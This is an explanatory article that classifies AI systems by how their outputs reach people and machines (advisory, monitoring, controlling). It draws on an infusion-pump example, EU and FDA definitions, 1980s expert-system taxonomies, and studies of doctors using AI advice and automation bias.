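# Classifying AI systems by how their outputs reach people and tools

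## Background: from an output to its effect

An AI system takes in information and produces a result, such as an estimate, a paragraph, or a new setting for a machine. Sometimes a person reads the result and decides whether to act on it. In other cases, software passes it straight to a machine, which acts on it. AI systems can be classified by this difference. An advisory system gives a person something to act on or ignore. A monitoring system watches a process and reports when it departs from what people expect. A controlling system changes things by default, without further human action.

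These classes describe how a program's output leads to its effects, and are a poor guide to how capable the program is. For example, a highly capable model that only answers a doctor's questions is classed as advising, while a crude rule wired to a valve is classed as controlling.

### One inference, three routes

A hospital infusion pump delivers fluid or a drug into a patient at a set rate. Suppose a program receives the pump's flow readings and the doctor's order, and infers that the pump is running too fast.

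In one version of the example, the program shows that inference on a screen only when a nurse opens it and asks how the infusion is going. The nurse may turn the pump down, or may leave it alone, knowing that a doctor raised the dose an hour ago. In another version, the inference sets off an alarm at the nurses' station without anyone asking, but somebody still has to walk over and adjust the pump. In the last version, software turns the inference into a command that slows the pump while the nurse is in another room.

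Hospitals use devices close to the last two versions. A US regulatory record republished by Innolitics describes infusion pumps that may detect a fault, such as air in the line or a blockage, and activate an alarm. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices closer to the command version, which adjust a patient's treatment automatically. A sensor measures something in the body, an algorithm works out a correction, and an actuator delivers the drug or energy. One of the agency's examples is a device that changes a drug's infusion rate as the patient's blood pressure changes. In *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia*, Sng, Tan and colleagues (2020) describe a painkiller pump they built on this plan, which ties drug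 delivery to the patient's oxygen saturation and heart rate.

The *output path* is everything an output passes through before it changes something, such as screens, people, programs and machines. The *recipient* is the person, program, machine or other AI that the output reaches first. A screen that only displays the output doesn't count as a recipient, but a program that sorts alarms and suppresses the minor ones does, because it determines whether a nurse hears an alarm.

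The calculation in the pump example could be identical in all three versions. An engineer who inspected only the calculation could not tell whether it advised a nurse or controlled a pump.

### The model and the system around it

In current AI, the calculation usually comes from a *model*, a trained program that turns an input into an output. An *AI system* is the model together with the software, tools, instructions and procedures through which people use it. People use the two terms interchangeably in everyday speech, and official documents often do too. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that the boundary between the terms was often ambiguous.

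Their own proposal is narrow. For present-day neural networks, a model consists of the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture needed to run them. A system adds an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, plus the configuration that joins the parts. In a chat assistant, the parameters belong to the model, and so does a small trained adapter added later to change its behaviour. The operator's standing instructions belong to the system, as does any database from which the assistant retrieves documents. Filters are harder to place, because some contain trained parameters of their own.

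Sun and colleagues conclude from this that the capacity to act lies in the system. A game-playing model produces a probability for each possible move, and other software makes the move. Some researchers disagree, as the paper notes, and hold that a bare model can already be a system. The EU's legislators share Sun and colleagues' view. A recital of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, treats a model as a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. Companies use the word "model" more loosely, applying it to a bundle of a model, filters and instructions that they sell together.

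People's procedures belong in a system because they help determine an output's effect. A puzzle that Sun and colleagues find in an influential 2019 definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, shows why. Under that definition, an AI system needs sensors, operational logic and actuators. A program that computes credit scores has no actuator of its own, so it would not qualify unless the bank employee who approves the loan counts as one. For tracing effects, the employee should count, because the score changes nobody's finances until the bank acts on it, and the bank's rules about when staff may depart from a score shape the outcome as much as the software does.

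A *tool* is a function outside the model that the system can call, such as a search, a file editor or a payment service. Some tools only read information, and others change something. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and using the results. An *expert system*, a type of program that goes back to the 1970s, applies rules taken from human specialists to a narrow problem such as diagnosing an infection.

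Other definitions of an agent include a lack of supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines an agent as a system that plans, carries out multi-step tasks and interacts with its environment "with little to no human oversight". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses similar wording. But a program can work through twenty steps and still wait for a person's approval before each one, so when classifying systems by output path, it's better to treat the number of steps separately from who can stop them.

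Expert systems mostly contain no trained parameters, so the narrow definition of a model doesn't fit them. Sun and colleagues wrote that definition only for AI built on neural networks, which they consider most in need of effective regulation at present. The output path is as relevant to expert systems as to newer systems. An expert system could reach the pump inference with one rule: if the measured rate exceeds the ordered rate by more than a tenth, conclude that the pump runs too fast. Somebody would still have to choose whether to show that conclusion on a screen, sound an alarm or send a command. Specialists in the 1980s sorted expert systems into ten categories, several of which already reflect that choice.

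### What the legal list of outputs leaves out

The best-known list of AI outputs is in Article 3(1) of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Its definition of an AI system gives four examples of what a system may generate: predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain each. A prediction estimates an unknown value from known ones. Content is new material such as text, images or music. A recommendation suggests an action, product or service, and a decision is a conclusion or choice that the system makes.

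The pump program could produce any of these four kinds of output. "At this rate the patient will have had the full dose by 3 a.m." is a prediction, a paragraph for the patient's chart is content, "lower the rate by a fifth" is a recommendation, and a new rate setting that takes effect at once is a decision.

The kind of output doesn't determine how it takes effect, though. The predicted dose might appear on a screen that no one reads until morning, or it might feed a controller that slows the pump whenever the prediction crosses a limit. Similarly, most generated text has no effect until someone reads it, but text can also be a command that a computer executes on arrival.

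Decisions fit the list less well than the other three kinds of output. The European Commission writes that a recommendation becomes a decision if it is "automatically applied". So "lower the rate by a fifth" is a recommendation on the nurse's screen and a decision when software carries it out, even though the wording is the same. The label therefore depends partly on the output's path. The Commission also states that the four kinds differ in their level of human involvement and that predictions require the least, but a few paragraphs later it describes decisions as fully automated, with no human intervention. These statements seem to conflict, because predictions can't require less involvement than none. The Commission may have meant the work of producing a prediction rather than its use, but it doesn't say so in the guidelines.

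The OECD (2024) classification framework, first published in 2022, separates a system's output from the action taken on it. A model produces a prediction, a recommendation or some other outcome, and an actuator, which may be a human or a machine, acts on it. The framework grades a system's autonomy by what the system can do without human involvement, regardless of the kind of output.

### Three questions about any output

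One can classify a system by asking who or what receives its output first, what happens if nobody does anything more, and what can still stop or undo the effect.

| Version | First recipient | If nobody does anything more | What can still stop or undo the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer on request | The nurse who asked | The pump keeps its current rate | The nurse can disregard the answer |
| Alarm | The nurse on duty | The alarm sounds and the pump keeps its current rate | The nurse can check the pump and dismiss the alarm |
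| Command | The pump | The pump slows down | A limit built into the pump can block the command; a nurse can reset the rate afterwards |

The middle question separates the command from the other two versions, because only the command changes the flow while everyone is busy elsewhere. It doesn't separate the alarm from the answer on request, which differ in what starts the report. The state of the pump triggers the alarm, while the nurse has to ask for the answer.

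Inaction can also harm the patient. If the inference is correct, the patient in the first version keeps receiving too much of the drug until a nurse thinks to ask, and the command version helps soonest. If the inference is wrong, perhaps because a flow sensor has failed, the command version acts before anyone has looked and deprives the patient of a drug that the doctor ordered. The FDA notes that automatic adjustment can reduce under- and overdosing and free staff for other care, but can also introduce hazards that a manually adjusted pump doesn't have.

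The answer to the last question should include a time. A nurse can turn the pump back up in seconds, but that doesn't undo the minutes the patient spent without enough of the drug. There may be an approval gate between the output and the effect, where nothing happens until a person agrees, or a veto, which lets a person stop something that would otherwise go ahead. How useful either one is depends on how much time it gives that person to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about agents, whose autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm.

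### What people use the classification for

Regulators, buyers and courts have to decide how much testing a system needs, how closely someone should supervise it, and who is responsible for the damage when it fails. How the system's outputs reach people and tools is relevant to all three decisions.

Whether a person reviews an output before it takes effect most clearly affects testing. A nurse who checks a program's output before it reaches the pump will catch some of the program's errors, but a device that controls the pump directly has to be safe without that check. For closed-loop devices, the FDA therefore discusses animal testing, computer simulation and studies of how staff use the device, as well as a fallback mode for when the device detects a fault in itself. The European Commission also calls a system's level of autonomy an important consideration for providers designing human oversight.

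Liability depends on who controlled which part of the path from output to effect. Sun and colleagues discuss a September 2025 case in which a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chat app, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added led the model to produce the material. A hospital that connected a general-purpose model to its pumps might face a similar argument, because the hospital, not the model's maker, linked the model's output to the pumps.

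The output path is only one factor in such decisions, and it isn't the main one in European law. Of the systems that the AI Act allows on the market, those it classes as high-risk carry the heaviest duties. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that classification depends to a large extent on intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A system can qualify as high-risk by serving as a safety component of a regulated product that must pass a third-party assessment. Under Article 3, a safety component includes any part whose failure endangers health. A pump alarm could meet that definition as readily as a pump controller, even though only the controller changes the dose. The draft gives postponed starting dates of December 2027 and August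 2028 for the high-risk duties.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, tested whether people can apply classes like these. It had more than 360 people classify AI systems using four frameworks, for over 1,800 classifications in total. Participants judged a system's impact fairly consistently but struggled to judge its autonomy. They did better on autonomy when the levels were called "action", "decision" and "perception" than when they were called "high", "medium" and "low". This gives some support to asking what a system does rather than how autonomous it is, though CSET didn't test the three questions above. Answers also varied more when the description of a system lacked a specific use. Someone told only that a program "analyses infusion data" can't tell whether it advises, monitors or controls unless the description also covers the nurse and the pump.

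## How expert systems were classified in the 1980s

*Building Expert Systems* (1983), by Hayes-Roth, Waterman and Lenat, sorted the uses of expert systems into ten categories. Clancey's *Heuristic Classification* (1985), a Stanford computer science department report, reprinted their definitions and then criticised them. The infusion pump can illustrate all ten categories.

| Category | Definition | Example with the infusion pump |
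|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Inferring situation descriptions from sensor data | Working out from the readings how fast the drug is flowing |
| Prediction | Inferring likely consequences of given situation | Estimating when the patient will have had the full dose |
| Diagnosis | Inferring system malfunctions from observables | Concluding that a blocked line explains the readings |
| Design | Configuring objects under constraints | Choosing a pump, tubing and drug concentration that suit the patient |
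| Planning | Designing actions | Drawing up a schedule of rate changes for the night |
| Monitoring | Comparing observations to plan vulnerabilities | Checking the flow at the points where the schedule could go wrong |
| Debugging | Prescribing remedies for malfunctions | Recommending a new line |
| Repair | Executing a plan to administer a prescribed remedy | Replacing the line |
| Instruction | Diagnosis, debugging, and repairing student behavior | Finding and correcting a trainee nurse's mistake |
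| Control | Interpreting, predicting, repairing, and monitoring system behaviors | Keeping the flow at the ordered rate all night |

A few of these definitions partly describe the output path. Debugging ends with a recommended remedy, whereas repair means carrying the remedy out. Control and instruction both include repair, so they also involve acting. The other definitions don't indicate who or what receives the result, and monitoring, for example, doesn't have to end in an alarm.

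### Clancey's objections to the list

Clancey's main complaint was that the categories overlap. Interpretation means working out from observations what something is doing, and diagnosis means working out what is wrong with it. Diagnosis already contains interpretation, because a program can't conclude that a drug line is blocked without knowing how the drug is flowing. Instruction and control also combine earlier entries. Clancey found the border between design and planning unclear too. The 1983 book treats automatic programming, in which a computer writes programs, as planning. But writing a program also involves fitting parts together under constraints, which is how the book defines design.

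Some of the overlap was probably intentional. Clancey thought the list deliberately built up from simple tasks to complex ones. *The Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Aikins and colleagues, 1982), a tutorial that Hayes-Roth co-wrote, describes a monitoring system as a partial diagnostic system and notes that planning always involves some prediction. Overlap does little harm in a list of things that experts do, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to put each program into exactly one category.

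Clancey also warned more generally that lists of problems tend to mix different kinds of things. A naive list might contain design, which is a problem; constraint satisfaction, which is a method; and model-based reasoning, which relies on a particular kind of knowledge. An engineer designing a chip could use all three at once.

Clancey thought it was a mistake to contrast "classification problems" with design problems. He regarded classification as a method, in which a program picks its answer from a list made in advance. R1, a program that configured mainframe computers for Digital Equipment Corporation, built each configuration from parts. If its makers could have listed every configuration beforehand, R1 could have picked one instead. Diagnosis can also be done by either method. A program can pick a single disease from a list, but when several diseases interact, there are too many combinations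 to list, so the program has to construct an explanation.

### Deriving the tasks from an input and an output

Clancey's own scheme starts from what a program reasons about, which he calls a system. He uses the word for any set of interacting objects that turns inputs into outputs, such as a stereo, a computer chip or a university, rather than for the program itself.

If *x* is the input, *S* the system and *y* the output, then *y* = *S*(*x*). Suppose that *x* is the rate at which a pump delivers a blood pressure drug, *S* is the way the patient's body responds to the drug, and *y* is the resulting blood pressure. Leaving one of the three unknown gives three tasks:

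- To identify is to find *S* when *x* and *y* are known. The program uses past rates and pressures to work out how this patient responds.
- To predict is to find *y* when *S* and *x* are known. The program forecasts the pressure that a given rate will produce.
- To control is to find *x* when *S* and the desired *y* are known. The program works out which rate will produce the pressure that the doctor wants.

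Monitoring and diagnosis are both kinds of identification, in which a program compares the actual system, *S*, with a standard one, *S*₀. A monitoring program detects any discrepancy between the observed pressure and *S*₀(*x*), the pressure that staff would expect at that rate. A diagnostic program explains the discrepancy by inferring how *S* differs from *S*₀, for example that the patient has become less sensitive to the drug. Clancey uses "interpretation" as the name for the whole group of analysis tasks, so it no longer overlaps with diagnosis as a separate category.

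Analysis deals with a system that already exists. Clancey grouped the tasks that create or change a system under synthesis. Specification sets the constraints that the system must meet, design works out a structure or a series of steps that meets them, and assembly puts the result together in the physical world. For example, R1 designed computers, and a robot that built a computer to R1's design would be assembling it. Clancey counted modification, such as editing a program or treating a patient with drugs, as a form of assembly.

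Planning falls under design in this scheme because Clancey considers planning and configuration to be two views of one problem. For example, a travel agent can plan a holiday as a series of steps for the traveller, or configure it as a set of hotels, restaurants and transport companies to serve the traveller.

Clancey dropped two of the original ten categories. He left out debugging because he considered it equivalent to diagnosis followed by modification, and instruction because it is a composite that doesn't apply to every system. The meaning of control changed most. It combined four activities in the 1983 list, but Clancey treated it as the single problem of finding the right input.

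An expert system can be described as a sequence of tasks. SOPHIE, which found faults in electronic circuits, monitored a circuit and then diagnosed it. The description depends on what one counts as part of the system. OCEAN, a commercial program, checked computer configurations that people had designed. This was monitoring if the system includes the human designer, but configuration, starting from a proposed solution, if the system is only the computer. Clancey preferred to call it configuration because OCEAN's purpose was to make the computer meet its specification rather than to correct the designer's reasoning.

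### Sorting by difficulty or by form of knowledge

Stefik and colleagues also began with tasks, which they catalogued as interpretation, diagnosis, monitoring, prediction, planning and design. They used the catalogue mainly to find out what makes expert problems hard, then classified ways of organising a program by the difficulties each could handle.

In the simplest case described by Stefik and colleagues, the data and knowledge are reliable, nothing changes while the program reasons, and there are few enough possible answers to check them all. They put the practical limit at about ten factorial, or 3.6 million answers, which would take roughly a day to check at 25 milliseconds each. The harder cases drop these assumptions one at a time. If the data are unreliable, the program may have to combine evidence from several sources. If the data change over time, it needs expectations that change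 with the situation. If there are too many answers to check, it needs a way to rule out whole groups at once. They also observed that programs for seemingly different tasks sometimes had nearly the same organisation, and that programs for similar tasks could be organised in radically different ways.

Hillyer's *A Knowledge-Based Expert Systems Primer and Catalog* (1985) grouped programs mostly by the form of their knowledge, such as many small rules or fewer large procedures. The small-rule group includes both REACTOR, which advises nuclear reactor operators on how to respond, and YES/MVS, which carries out a computer operator's actions by itself.

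These schemes helped people choose a reasoning method or a programming tool. Clancey, for instance, wanted builders to ask, before choosing a tool, whether they could list the system's possible answers in advance. The answer to that question can be the same whether a person or a machine acts on the system's output.

### The same task with different output paths

These schemes sort programs by the problem or by how they solve it, so a program's category doesn't show what happens to its answer. A program has solved a control problem in Clancey's sense once it finds the right infusion rate, whether it shows the rate to a nurse or sends it to the pump. The last step in his analysis of MYCIN, a medical program for infections, is modifying the patient's body or the infecting organism. But MYCIN only suggested treatments, as Hillyer notes, so a doctor still had to give them.

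A diagnostic program can also run a plant. *Experiences Using Knowledge-Based Reasoning in Online Control Systems* (Stanley, 1991) describes two industrial programs that diagnosed faults but used the diagnoses very differently. One, FALCON, monitored a DuPont nylon plant in Texas, using about 650 rules and 31 input variables, and announced faults to the operators. In its first months it detected five of the six actual faults of the types it covered. It also made nuisance announcements, so the engineers made it announce a fault only after detecting it repeatedly.

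The Reliable Water Company's program ran desalination plants in remote places, usually with no operator on site. After lightning caused a power failure, it could shut the plant down properly, find and reset the tripped circuit breaker, check the equipment and restart the plant. A wrong diagnosis in Texas would waste an operator's time or mislead an operator who trusted it, but at a desalination plant it could stop the water supply with no operator there to correct it. The program therefore had to catch more of its own errors. It routinely cross-checked its sensors and substituted a calculated value when one failed.

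Control programs varied in the same way. Stanley describes EPAK, a supervisory control system at Norway's largest paper mill. EPAK worked out changes to the machine's settings that would improve the paper and simulated their effects, but it had an approval gate that required a person to approve the changes.

*An Expert Systems Approach to Realtime, Active Management of a Target Resource* (Klein, 1985) describes JESQ, a program that switched between output paths every day. Klein built it to protect the disk space where jobs wait on a large IBM computer. If that space ran out, the operators had to restart the system, which could disrupt everyone's work. During the day JESQ gave the operators advice to review, and at night it sent commands directly to the computer.

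One of JESQ's rules applied when space was low, large jobs were waiting, and a printer set to accept only small jobs had almost run out of them. The remedy was to raise the printer's size limit so that the large jobs could print and free some space. This was a suggestion during the day and a command at night. A classification by task would put JESQ in the same category both times, because the problem, the rule and the conclusion were the same.

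### Consultation, on-line monitoring and active control

People who built expert systems had words for this difference. Klein observed that most expert systems were "session-oriented", meaning that a person consulted the program, which treated the outside world as fixed during the session. A few others ran continuously, and most of those alerted or advised people without acting themselves. Klein's examples include PDS, which raised an alarm when it detected a machine fault, and VM, which suggested changes to the treatment of patients on ventilators. Most of these systems had run only in simulated environments. One project at Carnegie Mellon University and Westinghouse did direct robots in a metal-forging cell, but its developers hadn't called it an expert system.

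Klein placed JESQ among the first expert systems to run continuously and exert "active control" over what they monitored. *On the Requirements of Active Expert Systems* (1987), a conference paper based partly on work on JESQ, makes a similar distinction between "consultative advisors" and active expert systems that operate as components of a larger physical environment.

These terms classify systems by the path their output takes. In the infusion pump example, consultation corresponds to the version that answers on request, on-line monitoring to the version that raises an alarm, and active control to the version that issues a command.

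The difference also affected how engineers built the programs. Klein points out that a person can interpret advice, so the builder of a consultative program can leave some of the reasoning to its user. JESQ, by contrast, had to output an exact command that the operating system would accept. It also had to allow for the effects of its own actions. After sending a command, it marked the readings that the command was supposed to change as unreliable and ignored them until it received new ones, because the command might have failed or not taken effect yet.

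By the end of the decade, at least one published list of categories used the output path to distinguish some expert systems. *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Uhrig, 1989) sorted most expert systems into monitoring, control, configuring, planning, scheduling and diagnostic systems. A monitoring system compares measurements with expected performance and, if they differ, notifies the operator or makes a recommendation. Uhrig defines a control system as a monitoring system that acts on the discrepancy, for example by opening a valve or turning on a heater. A monitoring system and a control system could therefore share all their reasoning and differ only in output path. Configuring, planning and scheduling are types of task, so the list mixes classification by task with classification by output path.

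Even then, people didn't use the word "control" consistently. Uhrig cites a survey by Bernard and Washio that identified 287 expert systems for the electric power industry and classified 8.7% of the applications as control. Yet Uhrig lists control among the applications that developers mostly intended to help human operators.

All the nuclear plant programs that Uhrig describes in detail were advisory. American utilities seemed reluctant to introduce expert systems that might interact with a plant's safety systems until the industry had settled several issues. One issue was testing, because an expert system that works with uncertain or incomplete data may have too many possible states for engineers to test them all.

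## Advisory systems: output that a person must act on

An advisory system's output has its intended effect only if a person acts on it. The nuclear plant programs of the 1980s worked this way. In *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on industries where mistakes can kill and found that AI's most common role in that research is still to give advice.

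### Advice and displayed data

Advisory output contains a conclusion that a person can adopt or reject, such as "the line is blocked" or "lower the rate by a fifth". A screen that shows only a pump's flow rate is not advisory, and it is wrong only if it misreports that rate. Advice can be wrong even when every reading behind it is correct.

Some displays are borderline cases. *Reasons For Physicians Not Adopting Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a screen that shows abnormal laboratory values in red and normal ones in black. The red conveys a small conclusion, that the value is outside the normal range, but the doctor still has to diagnose the patient and decide on treatment. The paper classes this screen as "passive" and a program that suggests diagnoses as "active". Klein used "active" differently, for programs such as JESQ that sent commands to a computer.

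### How the advice arrives

In a consultation, the user answers the program's questions and then receives a conclusion. *Analysis of a Multilevel Diagnosis Decision Support System and Its Implications* describes MYCIN, an infectious disease program, as the first prominent clinical consultation system. A doctor typed answers about the patient and the laboratory cultures, and MYCIN named the likely organisms and suggested drugs.

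Jack Myers, Harry Pople and Randolph Miller developed INTERNIST-1 at the University of Pittsburgh as a consultation program covering the whole of internal medicine. Miller (2002) reproduces part of one consultation in *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*. The doctor had entered findings including severe abdominal pain, a recent loss of consciousness and recent heart surgery. The program narrowed the explanations to a tear in the wall of the aorta or a heart attack. To distinguish between them, it asked the doctor about a history of diabetes and about relatives with heart attacks or Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder that weakens the aorta.

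In a critiquing system, the user first proposes a plan and the program then comments on it. *Medical Plan-Analysis* (Perry Miller, 1983) describes ATTENDING, which took an anaesthetist's plan for a patient and discussed its risks and the trade-offs between them. Miller contrasted this with programs that simulate a doctor's decisions and so, in effect, tell doctors how to practise medicine. Critiquing was supposed to have social, medical and legal advantages, but these were still predictions in 1983, when ATTENDING was in experimental use with trainees. Critiquing requires the user to have a plan, so it offers little to someone who doesn't know where to start.

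A program can also give a ranked list and leave the choice to the user. Quick Medical Reference (QMR), the successor to INTERNIST-1, could rank possible diagnoses from a handful of findings. Given a fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low proportion of red blood cells, it listed 135 possibilities, with a bacterial infection of the heart's lining at the top.

*A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Randolph Miller, 2010) describes the knowledge base that both Pittsburgh programs used. For each disease, it listed the findings that doctors had reliably reported and gave each finding two scores. The first, from 0 to 5, showed how strongly the finding suggested the disease. The second, from 1 to 5, showed how often patients with the disease had the finding. Fever scored 0 and 4 for alcoholic hepatitis, because it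 has far too many other causes but most patients with the disease have it. Mallory bodies, a type of protein clump in liver cells, scored 3 and 3, because alcoholic hepatitis is their most common cause but only about half of patients with the disease have them.

A single recommendation gives only the top answer, so the user doesn't see what came second or how close it was. A draft gives the user something nearly finished to edit and use, such as a referral letter or a page of code. It's still advice, because the letter does nothing until somebody sends it. But the user accepts every sentence they leave unchanged, including any they only skimmed.

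Today's language models can give advice in any of these forms. The same model, asked about the infusion pump, could question the nurse, comment on the nurse's plan, list five possible causes, name just one, or write the entry for the patient's chart.

### The "Greek Oracle" criticism

INTERNIST-1's developers came to think that consultation was the wrong form. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that so few doctors had accepted the early programs partly because developers had built them on an overambitious model of decision support. In that model, the doctor brought a case to the program and waited for an answer, as the ancient Greeks did with their questions at Delphi.

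Randolph Miller recalls that a case took 60 to 90 minutes, during which the doctor translated the patient's condition into the program's vocabulary of 5,000 findings, typed them in and watched the program work. This left the doctor passive during diagnosis, the part of the job that doctors train for. As Miller points out, few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case. Most therefore needed help with one step rather than a replacement for the whole process.

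In QMR, the doctor was the "pilot". The program answered narrow questions, such as which diseases resemble gout, within seconds or minutes. It could also critique a doctor's diagnosis by listing the findings the diagnosis explained, the expected findings the patient lacked, and the findings worth checking next.

The criticism was mainly about why doctors didn't use these programs, and it doesn't show that oracles give worse diagnoses. But Miller also concluded from it that researchers should test how well a person performs with the program, rather than how well the program performs alone.

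### Whether people do better with advice

Researchers have since run hundreds of experiments of this kind. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the paper is largely a study of advisory systems.

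On average, people with AI advice did better than people alone, by 0.64 on Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, so giving the task to the stronger of the two would have improved performance more.

The results also varied by type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination performed worse than the better party by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it performed better by 0.19. The second figure is based on only 34 of the 370 measured effects and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

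Whether the person or the AI was better alone made a larger difference. When the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination trailed it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

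Most of those experiments predate the wide use of language models. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the searching and reading. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier study. The pattern was much the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself.

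*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether a better procedure would close that gap. They gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, that produced its own assessment of a case, compared it with the doctor's, and summarized where the two agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the model after answering, and 85% when they consulted it from the start. The model alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract). The procedure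 brought doctors close to the model's score, but there was no sign that they improved on it.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses as the doctor and patient talk. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. The gain in an ordinary clinic could well be smaller, because the cases were deliberately hard, the unassisted doctors couldn't look anything up, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

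These experiments used GPT-4 or related models, which much stronger models have since replaced. If the earlier pattern holds, doctors will gain more from a stronger adviser than they did from GPT-4, but they will also fall further short of what the adviser could do alone.

### Automation bias

People advised by a good AI system perform worse than the system itself partly because they reject correct advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's first judgement and was right, the person switched only 34% of the time.

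The opposite error is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them.

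Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission in an experiment that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* considers the clearest of its kind. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, which shows that experience offers only partial protection. The researchers had made up the suggestions and included many errors, so a hospital can't use these figures to estimate how often its own staff would go wrong.

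Counting how often people agree with wrong advice can exaggerate the bias, because people also make the same mistakes unprompted. To account for this, Cusacovich and colleagues also ran their assistant during the unassisted consultations but hid its output from the doctor. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave a matching diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who didn't see it. The 17-point difference could be due to chance.

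The bias does not appear everywhere. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which researchers checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. They trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and it performed little better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, though the test could miss a doctor who accepted one wrong suggestion in an otherwise normal note.

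### What helps people reject wrong advice

An obvious remedy is to have people make up their own minds before they see the advice. Trainee general practitioners in Germany interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* typically did this, working out their own diagnosis and then using a language model to check it. One of them said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

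The evidence for this remedy is mixed. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no significant difference to the overall score, and doctors who saw the model's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The second-opinion arm may have been a flawed test, because the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer influenced the model even though the researchers had told it to analyse each case first. Committing to an answer may also make people less willing to change it. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people kept their own judgement 80% of the time when the AI was wrong, and nearly as often when it was right.

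Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they don't, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In a reanalysis of the ten datasets, this procedure was more accurate in every one than giving people advice, by 4.5 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It also let more of the AI's errors through, but the AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. Because the AI's answer counts as a vote and nobody has to be persuaded by it, the AI is hardly an adviser under this procedure.

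Showing alternatives also seems likely to help, because a list reminds the reader that the top answer might be wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

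| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's top answer correct | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Agreement with GPT-4's wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

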